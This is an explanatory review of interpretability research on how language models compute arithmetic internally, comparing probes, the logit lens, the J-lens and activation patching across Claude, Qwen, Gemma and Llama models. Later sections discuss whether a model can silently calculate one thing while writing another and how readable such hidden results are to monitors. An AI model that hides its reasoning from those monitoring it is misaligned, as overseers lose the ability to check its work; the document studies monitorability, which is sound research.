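In multiplication, partial information about the two numbers can be enough to predict part of the answer. The last digit of 7 × 24 depends only on the 7 and the 4, and the rough sizes of the two numbers narrow down the first digit. A probe could use these regularities to beat chance even if the model hadn't multiplied anything.

To find out what the model itself had computed, Batson preferred activation patching, replacing part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another run and checking whether the output changes to match. He collected the hidden states for many multiplication problems and averaged those from problems with the same answer. He then inserted the average into a run on a different problem. If the model writes the inserted answer, the hidden states must contain that answer in a form that the remaining layers can use. He also tried inserting averages over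 problems that shared only one digit of the answer, and hidden states from a single other problem.

At layer 20, the model was very unlikely to write the inserted answer. That probability rose from layer 22 and had levelled off by layer 24 in every version of the test. The logit lens had barely begun to change by then and showed the answer only in later layers. A probe on the same model had partial success long before the layers where inserting the answer worked. Batson suggested that a change of coordinates might make the answer visible sooner. These were informal experiments on one model, but they make it hard to treat either a probe's first success or the lens's first hit as the moment when the calculation finishes.

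Probes don't always succeed this early. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied three-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B IT, which has 26 layers and also writes digit by digit. They used probes to try to predict the first digit of the sum from the hidden state at the "=". To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, they trained small neural networks at layer 5 to recover the digits of the two numbers being added, and these were right between 88% and 100% of the time, depending on the digit. If the probes for the sum could have added the numbers themselves, they should already have succeeded at layer 5, but they reached high accuracy only in much deeper layers.

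This control is useful and takes little compute, but it isn't conclusive. The probes had only about 560 training problems, and a network might fail to learn addition from so few examples even with every digit available. Sun and colleagues think it most plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result that is already in the residual stream.

### Reading a mistake before the model makes it

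The results above concern answers that the model mostly gets right. When the model gets an answer wrong, the correct result and the output are different numbers, so researchers can look for each separately.

Sun and colleagues assembled 800 additions, half of which Gemma 2 2B IT answered incorrectly. They trained some probes to predict the first digit the model would write and others to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the last few layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. A probe for the true digit that copied the model's output would have been right only about half the time, so the hidden state must contain information about the correct answer that doesn't appear in the output.

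The researchers then used the probes to detect errors. One kind of detector predicts a mistake when the probe for the model's output and the probe for the true answer disagree. Another is a single network trained directly to predict whether the model will be right. In the early layers, all the detectors were near the 50% accuracy that one would get by always giving the same verdict. In the later layers, most exceeded 90% and some approached 95%.

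The detectors also worked on sums inside written reasoning. Sun and colleagues applied them, without further training, to steps from the model's solutions to addition-only word problems, where the detectors were about 85% accurate. The best detector, run on 685 steps, flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. When the researchers told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and made it redo the sum, it corrected at most 11.8% of the errors, or about 21. With the same wording, it left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

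This correction method didn't transfer reliably. Wen and colleagues tried it on their ten-digit additions, where it fixed 17.6% of Gemma-3-4B-IT's wrong digits but only 0.08% of Qwen3-4B's. Correcting digits from the hidden state itself worked better on Qwen3-4B. One probe read the last digit of the current column's sum, and another estimated the carry from the columns to the right. If the digit the model was about to write didn't fit any plausible combination of the two, they replaced it. This fixed about 30% of the wrong digits and raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%.

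However, a detector could predict errors even if the correct answer were nowhere in the hidden state. Of the Qwen3-4B errors that Wen and colleagues classified, 93% were off by exactly one, and these were most common where the columns to the right came close to the threshold for another carry. A detector could learn to flag such cases without any information about which digit is right. The probes that identify the correct digit are therefore better evidence that the model contains the correct answer than a detector that only predicts failure.

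A lens applied near the output is poorly suited to finding these errors, because it shows the wrong digit the model is about to write.

### What "complete before the output" can mean

In Yan's experiment, the correct sum first ranked top at most eight or nine layers before the end, and on many problems only one or two. Using patching, Batson found that Qwen 2.5 7B's answer is ready for the remaining layers to use at around layer 24 of 28. All of these layers belong to the forward pass that produces the next token of the answer, so the model writes nothing between when the answer becomes readable and when it outputs that token.

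So the answer, or at least its first digit in a model that writes digit by digit, can be complete before the last few layers, which only have to turn it into a token. This doesn't show that the model worked out the answer and stored it while writing something else. Evidence for that much stronger claim would have to come from other token positions.

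## Do the intermediate values of a longer calculation appear on the way?

In at least one large model, the intermediate values appear in the order the calculation needs them. The best evidence is the Claude Opus 4.5 experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in turn for the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". A study of a small Llama model also found intermediate values, using the logit lens. But an outside team failed to reproduce the J-lens's arithmetic results on a Qwen model.

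### Three numbers in Opus 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues read 25 evenly spaced layers, about one in every four on their percentage scale. At the final token, 21, 42 and 49 were all absent from the J-lens through roughly the first third of the network. They then rose in the ranking together until about layer 71, where they separated. The 21 reached first place, the 42 reached it about eight layers later, and the 49 reached it only in the final layers.

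The order is weaker evidence than it seems. The model can only write 49 if 49 ranks first at the end, so 49 would probably come last however the model did the sum. The only other pattern is that 21 comes before 42, which would happen half the time in a random order. It is more impressive that 21 and 42 each ranked above every other token in the vocabulary at some point, since neither is in the prompt or the output.

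The three expected values rose together, which is harder to interpret. The lens may have detected only that some number was coming, in which case other numbers, such as 22 and 43, might have risen too. The published chart tracks only the three expected values, so it can't rule this out.

Gurnee and colleagues report this result for one set of operands. Their interactive figure has sliders for changing the four numbers, but they don't say how many settings they tried or how often the result held. Their set of order-of-operations prompts covers more calculations, but its score doesn't measure whether the values appeared in sequence.

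### Changing the numbers without using the lens

A lens might show 21 at layer 71 because of its own quirks, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same steps with a form of activation patching that doesn't use the J-lens.

For the first step, they took many prompts in which the intermediate value was 21 and many in which it was some other number $v$. They averaged the hidden states in each group and added the difference between the averages to the residual stream at a single layer $L$:

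$$h_L \;\rightarrow\; h_L + \mu_L(v) - \mu_L(21)$$

Suppose $v$ is 30. If the model uses the patched value, it should now answer 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The researchers subtracted the score of 49 from the score of the new answer, so a positive result means the model has switched. They repeated this layer by layer for several values of $v$, then did the same for 42 and 49.

Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around layer 71. Replacing 42 changed it at around layer 79, and replacing 49 changed it only in the last few layers.

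| Value | First place in the J-lens | Patching changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | About layer 71 | About layer 71 |
| 42 | About layer 79 | About layer 79 |
| 49 | Final layers | Last few layers |

We would expect these narrow windows from a model that calculates in steps. Before it has added 4 and 17, prompts with the same first sum presumably have little in common at the answer position, so the difference between the averages contains little information about that sum, and inserting it has little effect. Once the model has doubled the 21, changing the 21 no longer affects the answer.

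The patch for 21 had no effect in the last layers, which also helps to rule out the possibility that it inserted a final answer directly. It could have done so if all the averaged prompts had ended in "* 2 + 7", because a group with a different first sum would then also have had a different final answer. But a patch that inserted the answer should have worked in the last layers too.

Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, found the arithmetic result particularly compelling. He thinks that getting the same layers from a second method rules out a fair number of ways the first result could be spurious. His main reservation is that the transition between steps could be more gradual than the chart suggests. Gurnee and colleagues read only some of the layers, so the eight layers between the appearance of 21 and that of 42 amount to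 about two readings.

### Which steps the lens can follow

The experiment that split Sonnet 4.5's hidden states into lens directions and an unnamed remainder shows the same sum in more detail. Gurnee and colleagues traced how strongly each part influenced the parts in the next layer. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 all appeared at the final token, in that order.

The researchers tested this by swapping one direction for another at every position in the upper half of the layers. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the answer to 133, while replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which step it entered. If the direction for 63 had merely pushed the model towards a particular output, it should have pushed it the same way both times. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the model goes on to calculate with the values the lens shows.

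The 42 depended on the 21 and, unexpectedly, on a direction for "doubled", so the model seems to have combined "times" and "2" into a single operation before applying it. Replacing that direction with one for "tripled" changed the top answer to 70, the correct result for 21 × 3 + 7.

The lens shows much less of the two additions. In the first, the 21 appeared already computed. It received some input from a direction for "seventeen" and from the unnamed remainder at the "17", but none from the 4. Swapping the direction for 4 or the one for 17 had similarly little effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition happens outside the part of the hidden state that the J-lens can name. In the last addition, swapping the direction for 7 made the implied answer much more likely, but 49 remained the top answer. They suggest that the model may also partly fuse "+ 7" into one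 operation that has no single token.

The J-lens therefore shows the results of steps better than the steps themselves. Most of the influence on Sonnet 4.5's answer passed through the remainder that the lens left unnamed, and the researchers chose which part of the network of influences to display. The labels are also approximate. The researchers grouped several similar directions under "21", including ones for "twent", 26 and 29, because the method can pick a close but wrong label while a value is still forming.

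### Numbers do worse than countries

The paper's larger tests of unwritten steps use facts instead of sums. One uses 50 prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the model has to identify the spider before it can answer 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Swaps like this made the expected new answer the model's first choice on 70% of the prompts for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

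A swap like this could succeed only because the direction for "spider" contains a trace of "8", so that removing it weakens the old answer. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers' directions. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percentage points earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes "8".

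Numbers behaved differently from countries in another of their experiments. The researchers put the same item into several prompts, each about a different property of it, such as a country's capital, language or continent. They then swapped the item's lens direction for that of another item of the same kind. The model gave the answer that fitted the new item in 42 of 48 swaps for countries, but in none of the 48 for number words.

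The swaps of 21 and 42 may have succeeded because the model had to calculate those numbers, whereas the prompt supplied the number words. The prompt also supplied the 4 and the 17, and swapping their directions had no effect either. A model may represent a number it has just read in a form that the J-lens captures poorly, but a result it has just calculated in a form that the lens captures well. The 7 in the last addition fits this explanation only loosely, because swapping it had a partial effect.

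Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failures with number words. The model may handle small whole numbers outside the part of the hidden state that the lens can decode, or its working representation of them may not match the directions for the number tokens. They also found that the directions for number words were only weakly present before any swap, so there was little for the swap to replace.

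### A hit rate for a small open model

The Opus result has no success rate, but Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) provide one for a much smaller model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2-3B, in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*. They tested whether the model calculates 3 × 3 = 9 on the way to answering "2 + 3 * 3 =".

They built 8,547 expressions from three numbers between 1 and 9 and two operators. One operator was an addition or subtraction, and the other a multiplication or division. The expressions varied the order of the operators and the position of any brackets, and every result along the way was a positive whole number. The model answered 4,401 of them correctly, just over half, and the researchers analysed only these. This restriction is sensible because a model that gets the answer wrong may never have formed the right intermediate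 value.

The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and accepted different forms of a number, such as "11", "eleven" and "eleventh". The intermediate value appeared in 2,799 of the 4,401 problems (63.6%). It appeared between layer 16 and the last layer, 27, most often around layers 18 and 19. The researchers chart the frequency for each layer.

Layers 18 and 19 are about 67% to 70% of the way through this model, close to the point where 21 reached first place in Opus 4.5. The two studies used different lenses and scoring rules, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

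Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues say in their methods section that a value counts as a hit if it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens, but in their results section they say that it appeared as the top one. A top-ten rule is much easier to satisfy, so the meaning of 63.6% depends on which description is right. They also report no control for chance, such as how often an unrelated number would have passed the same test.

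Some of the hits may not reflect an intermediate step. In (3 + 4) × 1, the intermediate value and the answer are both 7. The model answered every analysed problem correctly, so the lens must show 7 at the last layer, and the problem counts as a hit however the model solved it. If the numbers are evenly spread, one in nine expressions of the form (a + b) × c has c = 1. In 4 × 1 + 5, the intermediate value is 4, which is already in the prompt. Baeumel and colleagues found that numbers from the prompt often rank first in the middle layers of GPT-NeoX-20B, so a lens could show a 4 here before any multiplication. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues don't report removing such cases.

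To find where the intermediate value comes from, they applied the unembedding matrix separately after attention and after the MLP at the layer where the value first appeared. In every case, the value ranked first only after the MLP. This is consistent with attention collecting the numbers and the MLP combining them.

The 1,602 problems without a hit are hard to interpret, because the model may have formed the intermediate value in a way the logit lens can't read or reached the answer in another way. Since each problem uses only three small numbers, the model could have memorised some of the answers.

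### A probe that could do the arithmetic itself

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the intermediate value, in case the model held it in a form the lens couldn't show. The probes had a high $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the true values that their predictions account for) from just after layer 0. They conclude that the model's hidden states encode the intermediate calculation from that point on.

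This is weak evidence that the model has calculated anything so early because, like the early probe on Qwen 2.5 7B, this one could be doing the arithmetic itself. A weighted sum of the hidden state's entries can add or subtract two readable operands exactly. It can't multiply, but for small numbers it can come close. When every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 9 is equally common, the formula

$$a \times b \approx 5a + 5b - 25$$

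accounts for 88% of the variation in the products. For 6 × 7, it gives 40 instead of 42.

The shortcut may not explain the whole score, because the brackets determine which two numbers to combine, and a single weighted sum can't easily account for that. But it could explain much of the gap between the probe, which succeeds after layer 0, and the lens, which shows nothing until layer 16. The researchers could have checked this by training the probe on some pairs of operands and testing it on others with unusual products, for which a linear formula is inaccurate.

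### What removing attention shows

The researchers set the output of attention to zero in one layer at a time to see which layers the intermediate values depend on. Without attention in layer 0, the model got 95.7% of the problems wrong. The error rate was 42.2% for layer 1, 21.1% for layer 5 and 24.2% for layer 7. Removing attention from a layer after 19 had little effect.

Removing attention also made the intermediate value appear less often in the lens. This effect was strongest in layers 5, 11 and 19 according to the text, but in layers 9, 13 and 19 according to the chart's caption. The experiment can't show that the model uses the intermediate value. Attention brings the operands together, so removing it would disrupt the sum whether or not the model used that value.

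In a last experiment, the researchers tried to make the model calculate 2 + 3 × 3 in the wrong order, as (2 + 3) × 3, and answer 15 instead of 11. They exchanged some entries between the vectors for "+" and "*" at layer 0, which they chose by measuring how much each one raised the score of the wrong-order answer. They report that the exchange changed the model's top answer in multiple cases but give no success rate.

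If the method works reliably, the exchanged entries affect how the model orders the operations. But this doesn't show that the model uses the 9 from 3 × 3. To test that, the researchers would have to replace the 9 with, say, 12 and see whether the model answers 14, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the 21 in Opus 4.5.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda tested the J-lens with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using an advance draft that Anthropic shared with them. They fitted a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens of every prompt, where the vectors were unusually large. Nanda expected some results to differ because Qwen is a different and weaker model, so he looked for broadly similar behaviour.

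He mostly found it. When the team asked the model to think of something and name it, swapping lens directions had a weak effect of the expected kind. Telling the model to hold a concept in mind while it copied unrelated text worked moderately well. An analysis of which layers resemble one another showed blocks of layers like those in Anthropic's models, but less clean.

The results were more mixed on the tests of intermediate concepts, for which the team had to write new prompts.

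| Test | Nanda's verdict on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Translation | Replicated |
| Misspellings | Replicated |
| Word associations | Replicated, despite poor scores |
| Multi-step facts | Weak, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhyme | Failed to replicate |
| Order of operations | Failed to replicate |

Nanda counts the associations as a success because his prompts allowed only one correct word, which made the test very hard, and because related words ranked far above others in the examples he looked at. This judgement is reasonable but lenient, since it rests partly on inspecting the outputs by hand.

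The multi-step facts are more relevant to arithmetic. The lens seemed to work at first, but swapping the direction for the final answer always had a larger effect than swapping the one for the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his facts were too easy. If a model stores France and Paris as closely related vectors, it may not need to go through France to reach Paris, and swapping one partly swaps the other. So the test couldn't show that France was a separate step.

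Nanda suggests that the failures on rhyme and arithmetic could come from experimenter error or from Qwen's weaker abilities. Experimenter error is plausible because the team hadn't spent much time improving its prompts. Weaker abilities would mean that Qwen can't do these sums in a single pass, or does them without forming the intermediate values. Nanda advises anyone repeating the work to choose problems that the model can solve without written reasoning. It would help to tell the explanations apart if the sums Qwen gets right were scored separately from those it gets wrong. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues did something similar by keeping only correct answers. Qwen also splits numbers into digits, which could prevent the lens from showing 21 even if Qwen had computed it.

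Nanda says only that the arithmetic result failed to replicate, so we can't tell whether the intermediate values ranked somewhat too low or were no easier to find than unrelated numbers. The failure is good evidence that the J-lens doesn't reveal arithmetic in every capable model under ordinary conditions. It is weaker evidence against the Opus result, which Nanda still believes, because that result came from a different model and a separate patching test supported it.

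### Later lenses and smaller models

Other researchers have since applied the J-lens to smaller models, with mixed results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure, though GPT-2 is far weaker than the models in which Anthropic reported its findings. The online chapter *The Jacobian lens* tests a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Out of 1, the J-lens scored 0.039 on the rhyme test and the logit lens 0.031. On the association test, they scored 0.053 and 0.003, so both lenses found almost nothing on either test. Rhyme was also one of Nanda's two failures, which gives some support to his suggestion that weaker models form fewer intermediate concepts that a lens can read.

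But the lens itself may be part of the problem. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how derivatives pass backwards through the model so that fewer errors build up. The resulting lens shows intermediate values more consistently and finds some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses entirely.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, modify the J-lens further to make the J++ lens. The original J-lens gives every token position in its sample equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts the hidden states at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, these weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also includes the R-lens's change and filters out irrelevant tokens that keep appearing.

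Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that, across their tests, the new lens finds the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They present this work as preliminary, and their summary includes no separate result for arithmetic. However, their online demonstration runs on Qwen 3.6 27B, the model on which Nanda's arithmetic test failed, so other researchers can repeat that test with the new lens.

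## Can a calculation be read while the model is writing something else?

In some of Anthropic's Claude models, the J-lens can rank the result of a sum done silently first while the model copies an unrelated sentence. It is less clear where the model does the sum and how often a wrong number would also rank first.

Finding a calculation in the intermediate layers while the model is writing something else matters more for safety than finding a number just before the answer, because a model that can calculate this way could, in principle, work on one problem while writing about another.

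### A sum behind a sentence about a painting

In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. The model writes "crookedly" as three tokens, "cr", "ook" and "edly", and the researchers read the J-lens at "ook".

The lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine" and then "seven", with "answer" and "equals" alongside. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the sentence.

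The middle of a word is a good place to look for a calculation, because only one continuation makes sense there. After "the", a lens might show a noun just because that noun could come next. But no ordinary text continues "crook" with "seven", so a readout of "seven" there is hard to explain as a guess about the next token.

When the prompt told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, "orange" was the top token at "ook" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked near it. Words describing the task, such as "thinking", "imagine" and "fruit", also ranked first at intermediate layers.

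The model may have done the sum before it reached "ook", even though "nine" and then "seven" appear there. It had read the whole expression before it began to copy, so it could have calculated the answer then and carried the result forward. If "nine" formed at layer 60 of some position in the prompt and "seven" at layer 70, attention could bring each to "ook" at around the same layer, because it copies what another position contains at the same depth. The lens would then show the same sequence even though the model had calculated nothing at "ook".

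Researchers could test this by cutting "ook" off from all earlier positions after the early layers, much as Mamidanna and colleagues did with the last position of their sums. If "seven" still appeared, the model must have computed it at "ook". Where the model computed it matters for the claim that a model can calculate and copy at the same time, though it may not matter much to a safety researcher who only wants to know whether hidden results are readable.

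### How the instruction changes the hit rate

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment over many trials, with several phrasings of each instruction and Claude models of different sizes. Some trials asked the model to think of a category, such as citrus fruits, and others asked it to evaluate an expression. Both kinds of trial used the any-cell rule, which requires the target to be the J-lens's top token only once, at any layer and position. The sentence about the painting has about eleven tokens, and the researchers normally read 25 layers, which gives about 275 cells.

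They compared five conditions, which had very different hit rates.

| Condition | What the prompt does | Hit rate for categories and sums |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Tells the model to concentrate on the target while it writes | Highest |
| Mention | Names the target, with no instruction about it | Only slightly lower, a hit on most trials |
| Don't think | Forbids the model to think about the target | About the same as mention |
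| Ignore | Calls the target irrelevant to the task | Well below mention, but above zero |
| No instruction | Asks for the copying alone | About zero |

The paper's charts show that the rate tended to rise with model size under the focus instruction. For sums alone, a related experiment found that the answer reached the top five somewhere in the response on 95% of trials. The rate for first place could be lower because that is a stricter criterion.

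The gap between focus and mention is small, so the model hardly needs an instruction to calculate. For the sums, the mention prompt presumably includes the expression but not its answer, as the focus prompts do. If so, the model often works out 3² − 2 simply because it has seen the expression, and the experiment is better evidence that the model calculates without being asked while copying than that it controls what it calculates. If the prompt did include the answer, a hit would only mean that the model was repeating a number it had read.

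There is some evidence that models can also suppress a calculation when instructed. Telling them that the sum was irrelevant lowered how often the lens showed the result in every model, while forbidding them to think about the sum had little effect. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect in people, who tend to think more about something when told to suppress the thought. In other suppression experiments, when a model failed to suppress a forbidden thought, the lens also showed "damn". A lower rate doesn't show that the model skipped the sum, because it might have done the sum and kept the result in a form that the lens displays less strongly.

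The no-instruction prompt almost certainly left out the expression. Mentioning the expression was enough for a hit on most trials, so a no-instruction prompt that included it should have scored far above zero.

The baseline therefore shows only that "seven" doesn't come from the sentence about the painting or from copying in general. It doesn't show how often "six" or "eight" would rank first when the prompt contains arithmetic. Reading 3² − 2 could raise many small numbers in the ranking, and each would have the same 275 chances to reach first place. The mention condition can't settle this either, because it also contains the expression.

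### Doing a sum and holding a thought at once

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model two silent tasks while it copied the same sentence. One prompt asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals. Fruit words and animal words alternated in the ranking at the token "ook", but neither appeared at "on".

Another prompt paired citrus fruits with 3² − 2, and here the two results appeared at different tokens, the fruit at "ook" and the answer to the calculation at "on".

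To measure this over many prompts, the researchers took every token where one task had a word in the J-lens's top ten and calculated how often the other task did too. For comparison, they calculated how often the two would have coincided if each had been the only silent task in its own prompt.

| Silent tasks | Both in the top ten | Expected from separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
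| A concept and a sum | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts therefore shared tokens about as often as expected, while a concept and a sum mostly appeared on different tokens. The sum's answer reached the top five on 72% of trials when there was another silent task, down from 95% when the sum was the only one, the largest drop of any task.

The researchers interpret this to mean that an ongoing calculation excludes other content from the tokens it occupies. That would suggest the model does at least part of the sum while copying, since a stored result should be no harder to hold than a stored fruit. But the top-ten rule could exaggerate the separation. A sum may bring "nine", "equals", "answer" and several nearby numbers with it, and these could push "orange" out of the top ten even if the model represented oranges as strongly as before. Comparing the strength of each lens direction instead of its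 rank would help distinguish the two explanations.

The experiment also shows why the scoring rule allows any position. With one silent task, the answer appeared at "ook", and with two, it appeared at "on". A researcher who checked only the position found in the first prompt would have missed the answer in the second.

### Counting characters without being asked for a number

In the copying task, the model writes the same sentence whether it has computed seven, eight or nothing, so swapping "seven" for another number can't show whether the model uses the sum. A task that ends with the answer makes this test possible.

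In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. They read the lens at the line break after the second line, which had 40 characters. The lens showed "lines", "sentence" and "length" in the early readable layers and "forty" in the intermediate ones. The nearby values 39, 41 and 43 also appeared, along with "thirty" and "fifty". Unlike in the copying task, the model was reading a passage rather than writing one.

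The measure here is precision, the share of top-ranked number tokens that match the true width. It is stricter than the any-cell rule in one respect, because wrong numbers lower the score. On Opus 4.5, precision ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the prompt phrased the task. Some prompts said to count the characters, while others asked less directly for the column number. Even with the best wording, 44% of the top-ranked numbers were wrong, although a 41 in place of a 40 is a much smaller mistake than a random number.

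For the causal test, the researchers showed the model a passage with lines of a fixed width and gave it one of three tasks. They then ran each task again, swapping the lens directions for 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69 at every position.

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break at about the right column | Line break unchanged |
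| Report the character count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The first-letter task is the most informative about hidden calculation. The model never writes a number in this task, yet numbers appeared at more positions than when it had to report one. Changing those numbers changed the model's answer from F, for "forty-six", to S, for "sixty". The count is therefore an intermediate value that the model uses but doesn't write, like the 21 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The letter alone isn't enough to confirm the exact value, since "seventy" also begins with S.

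The reported count after the swap was 65, although an exact exchange would have turned 46 into 66. An imprecise original count could explain the difference. If the lens held some 45 as well as 46, the swap would have produced some 65 as well as 66.

These results held across eleven passages. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. The answer reliably followed the swap in the two tasks that asked about the count, but the line breaks did not.

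While the model was continuing the passage, the lens showed no numbers, so the swap had very little to exchange in those directions. The unchanged line breaks therefore mostly confirm what the readout had already suggested, that the count controlling the line break is somewhere else in the hidden state. The lens shows the count only when the model is asked about it, which matters for anyone who wants to monitor a model.

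Smaller models may not separate the two uses so neatly. *JLence* didn't run the counting task, but it tried the related swap of "Spanish" for "French". Its models named the language as French, as Sonnet 4.5 had, but unlike Sonnet 4.5 they also continued the Spanish passage in French. The reproduction's swap may have been cruder than the original, or small models may use the same directions for naming a language and writing in it.

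### Holding a word in mind in open models

The copying task is based on a simpler experiment that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran on Claude models in 2025. The prompt told the model to write a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. Lindsey used a vector for each word rather than a lens. He built the vector from the model's hidden states on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, then measured how closely the hidden states during the copied sentence pointed in the same direction.

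Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect on open models. One ran Gemma 3 27B on every combination of 50 words and 50 sentences. The word's vector was more strongly present when the model was told to think about the word, but only from about layer 30 of 62 onward. When told not to think about the word, the model was almost indistinguishable from one that had never seen it.

The size of the effect depended on how it was measured. With the word vectors, the difference was smaller than the variation between unrelated words. The researcher then used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained to describe a hidden state in words and reconstruct the state from that description. A language model scored each description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the word. The average score was 54.4 with the instruction to think about the word, 1.2 with the instruction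 not to, and 0.04 when the prompt never mentioned it.

A control experiment by Gurnee and colleagues may help explain the disagreement. They told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. In this and three similar tasks, the instruction raised the J-lens score for the name of the imagined property (here, "Python") by several standard deviations. A probe for the property itself, with the lens directions removed, moved by at most about one standard deviation, whereas genuine examples moved it by three to six. An instruction to imagine something therefore seems to change only a small part of the hidden state. If Gemma works similarly, a measure that compares whole hidden states would find only a weak effect.

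In the Gemma experiment, the model failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of the 2,500 runs with the instruction to think about a word, usually because it had worked the word into the sentence. The researcher excluded these runs, and anyone looking for an unwritten 7 would likewise have to exclude runs in which the model writes 7. The word was also strongest after tokens such as "the", "of" and "in", where it could plausibly have come next. Some of what looks like a thought held in the background may therefore be a rejected guess about the next token. That explanation works poorly for "seven" in the middle of "crookedly", but the any-cell rule also counts hits at "on" and "the", where it is more plausible.

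A second team tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The team supplied the copied sentence themselves, so the word couldn't leak into it. When told to think about the word, all 14 models represented it more strongly than unrelated words. In the largest Qwen models, this representation faded by the last layer, much as the J-lens reading turns to "edly" at the end.

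The team found no clear trend with size, and suspect that the instruction simply marks certain tokens as worth attending to. In the J-lens results on Claude, by contrast, larger models tended to do better. The two findings needn't conflict, because a model can hold "aquariums" in mind just by carrying forward a word from the prompt, but it has to calculate to show "seven", and larger models are generally better at that.

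Neither of these open-model experiments tested arithmetic. They make it more believable that a model could keep a result available while writing something else, but they provide no evidence that an open model can calculate one silently.

### Is the answer there before the written working starts?

When a model writes out a chain of thought, it begins with text other than the answer. Researchers have asked whether the answer is already settled when the model starts writing. They usually train a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any of the working is written, and test whether it can predict a number that the model will write only later.

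Whether a probe can recover a number early depends mainly on how many steps it takes to compute. Probes can often recover the result of a single step before the model starts writing out its working, but they mostly can't recover a result that takes several steps until the model has written some of the earlier ones. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a probe might recover 21 at the start but not 49. The coarse early signal that Xu et al. found fits this pattern.

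A limited number of layers would produce this pattern. The numbers for the first step are all in the prompt, so the model can combine them in one forward pass. The second step needs the result of the first, and each further step leaves fewer layers for the rest. The limit varies between models. Opus 4.5 completes all three steps of this sum in a single pass, so results from weaker models may understate how much a stronger one has computed before it starts to write.

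A successful probe doesn't prove that the answer is fixed. The probe itself may have done a simple addition with numbers from the prompt, and even a result the model has computed could still change. A more direct test is to alter the written steps. If researchers replace the written 21 with 31 and the model then answers 69, it is calculating from the text, whatever the probe found at the start. If it still answers 49, the written steps probably had little to do with the result.

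## How often would a wrong number pass the same test?

Suppose a lens ranks "seven" first in some cell while a model computes 3² − 2 without writing it out. This result means little until we know how often "six" or "eight" would also rank first in some cell. The base rate is how often a number unrelated to the problem would pass the same test. A hit rate of 80% is strong evidence if the base rate is 5%, but almost no evidence if it is 75%.

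### Many chances to be right

When a rule accepts a hit in any cell, a wrong number gets as many chances as there are cells. Let $p$ be the probability that it scores in one cell. It misses that cell with probability $1-p$. If the cells are independent, it misses all $m$ of them with probability $(1-p)^m$, so the base rate is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

Reading a lens at 25 layers and 12 positions gives 300 cells.

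| Cells searched | Base rate if p = 0.001 | Base rate if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 25 (one position) | 2.5% | 22% |
| 300 (twelve positions) | 26% | 95% |

These values of $p$ are illustrative. If every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 were equally likely to rank first, $p$ would be about 0.00002, and the base rate over 300 cells would be about 0.6%. Searching many cells therefore rarely turns up a given wrong number by chance, unless something about the prompt or the lens makes certain numbers much more likely than the average token.

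The cells aren't independent. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so a token that ranks first at one layer often still ranks first at the next, and attention copies information between positions. If the 300 cells behaved like 30 independent ones, $p$ = 0.01 would give a base rate of 26% instead of 95%. The formula therefore tends to overstate how often a wrong number would pass within a single trial.

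However, errors can also repeat from one trial to the next. If every trial uses the same sentence about a painting, a quirk that puts "one" at the top after a certain word could do so every time, and running more trials wouldn't average it out.

### Small answers

An arithmetic prompt can make numbers in general, both right and wrong, more prominent in a model's intermediate layers. This happened in GPT-NeoX-20B's middle layers and when Sonnet 4.5 silently counted characters.

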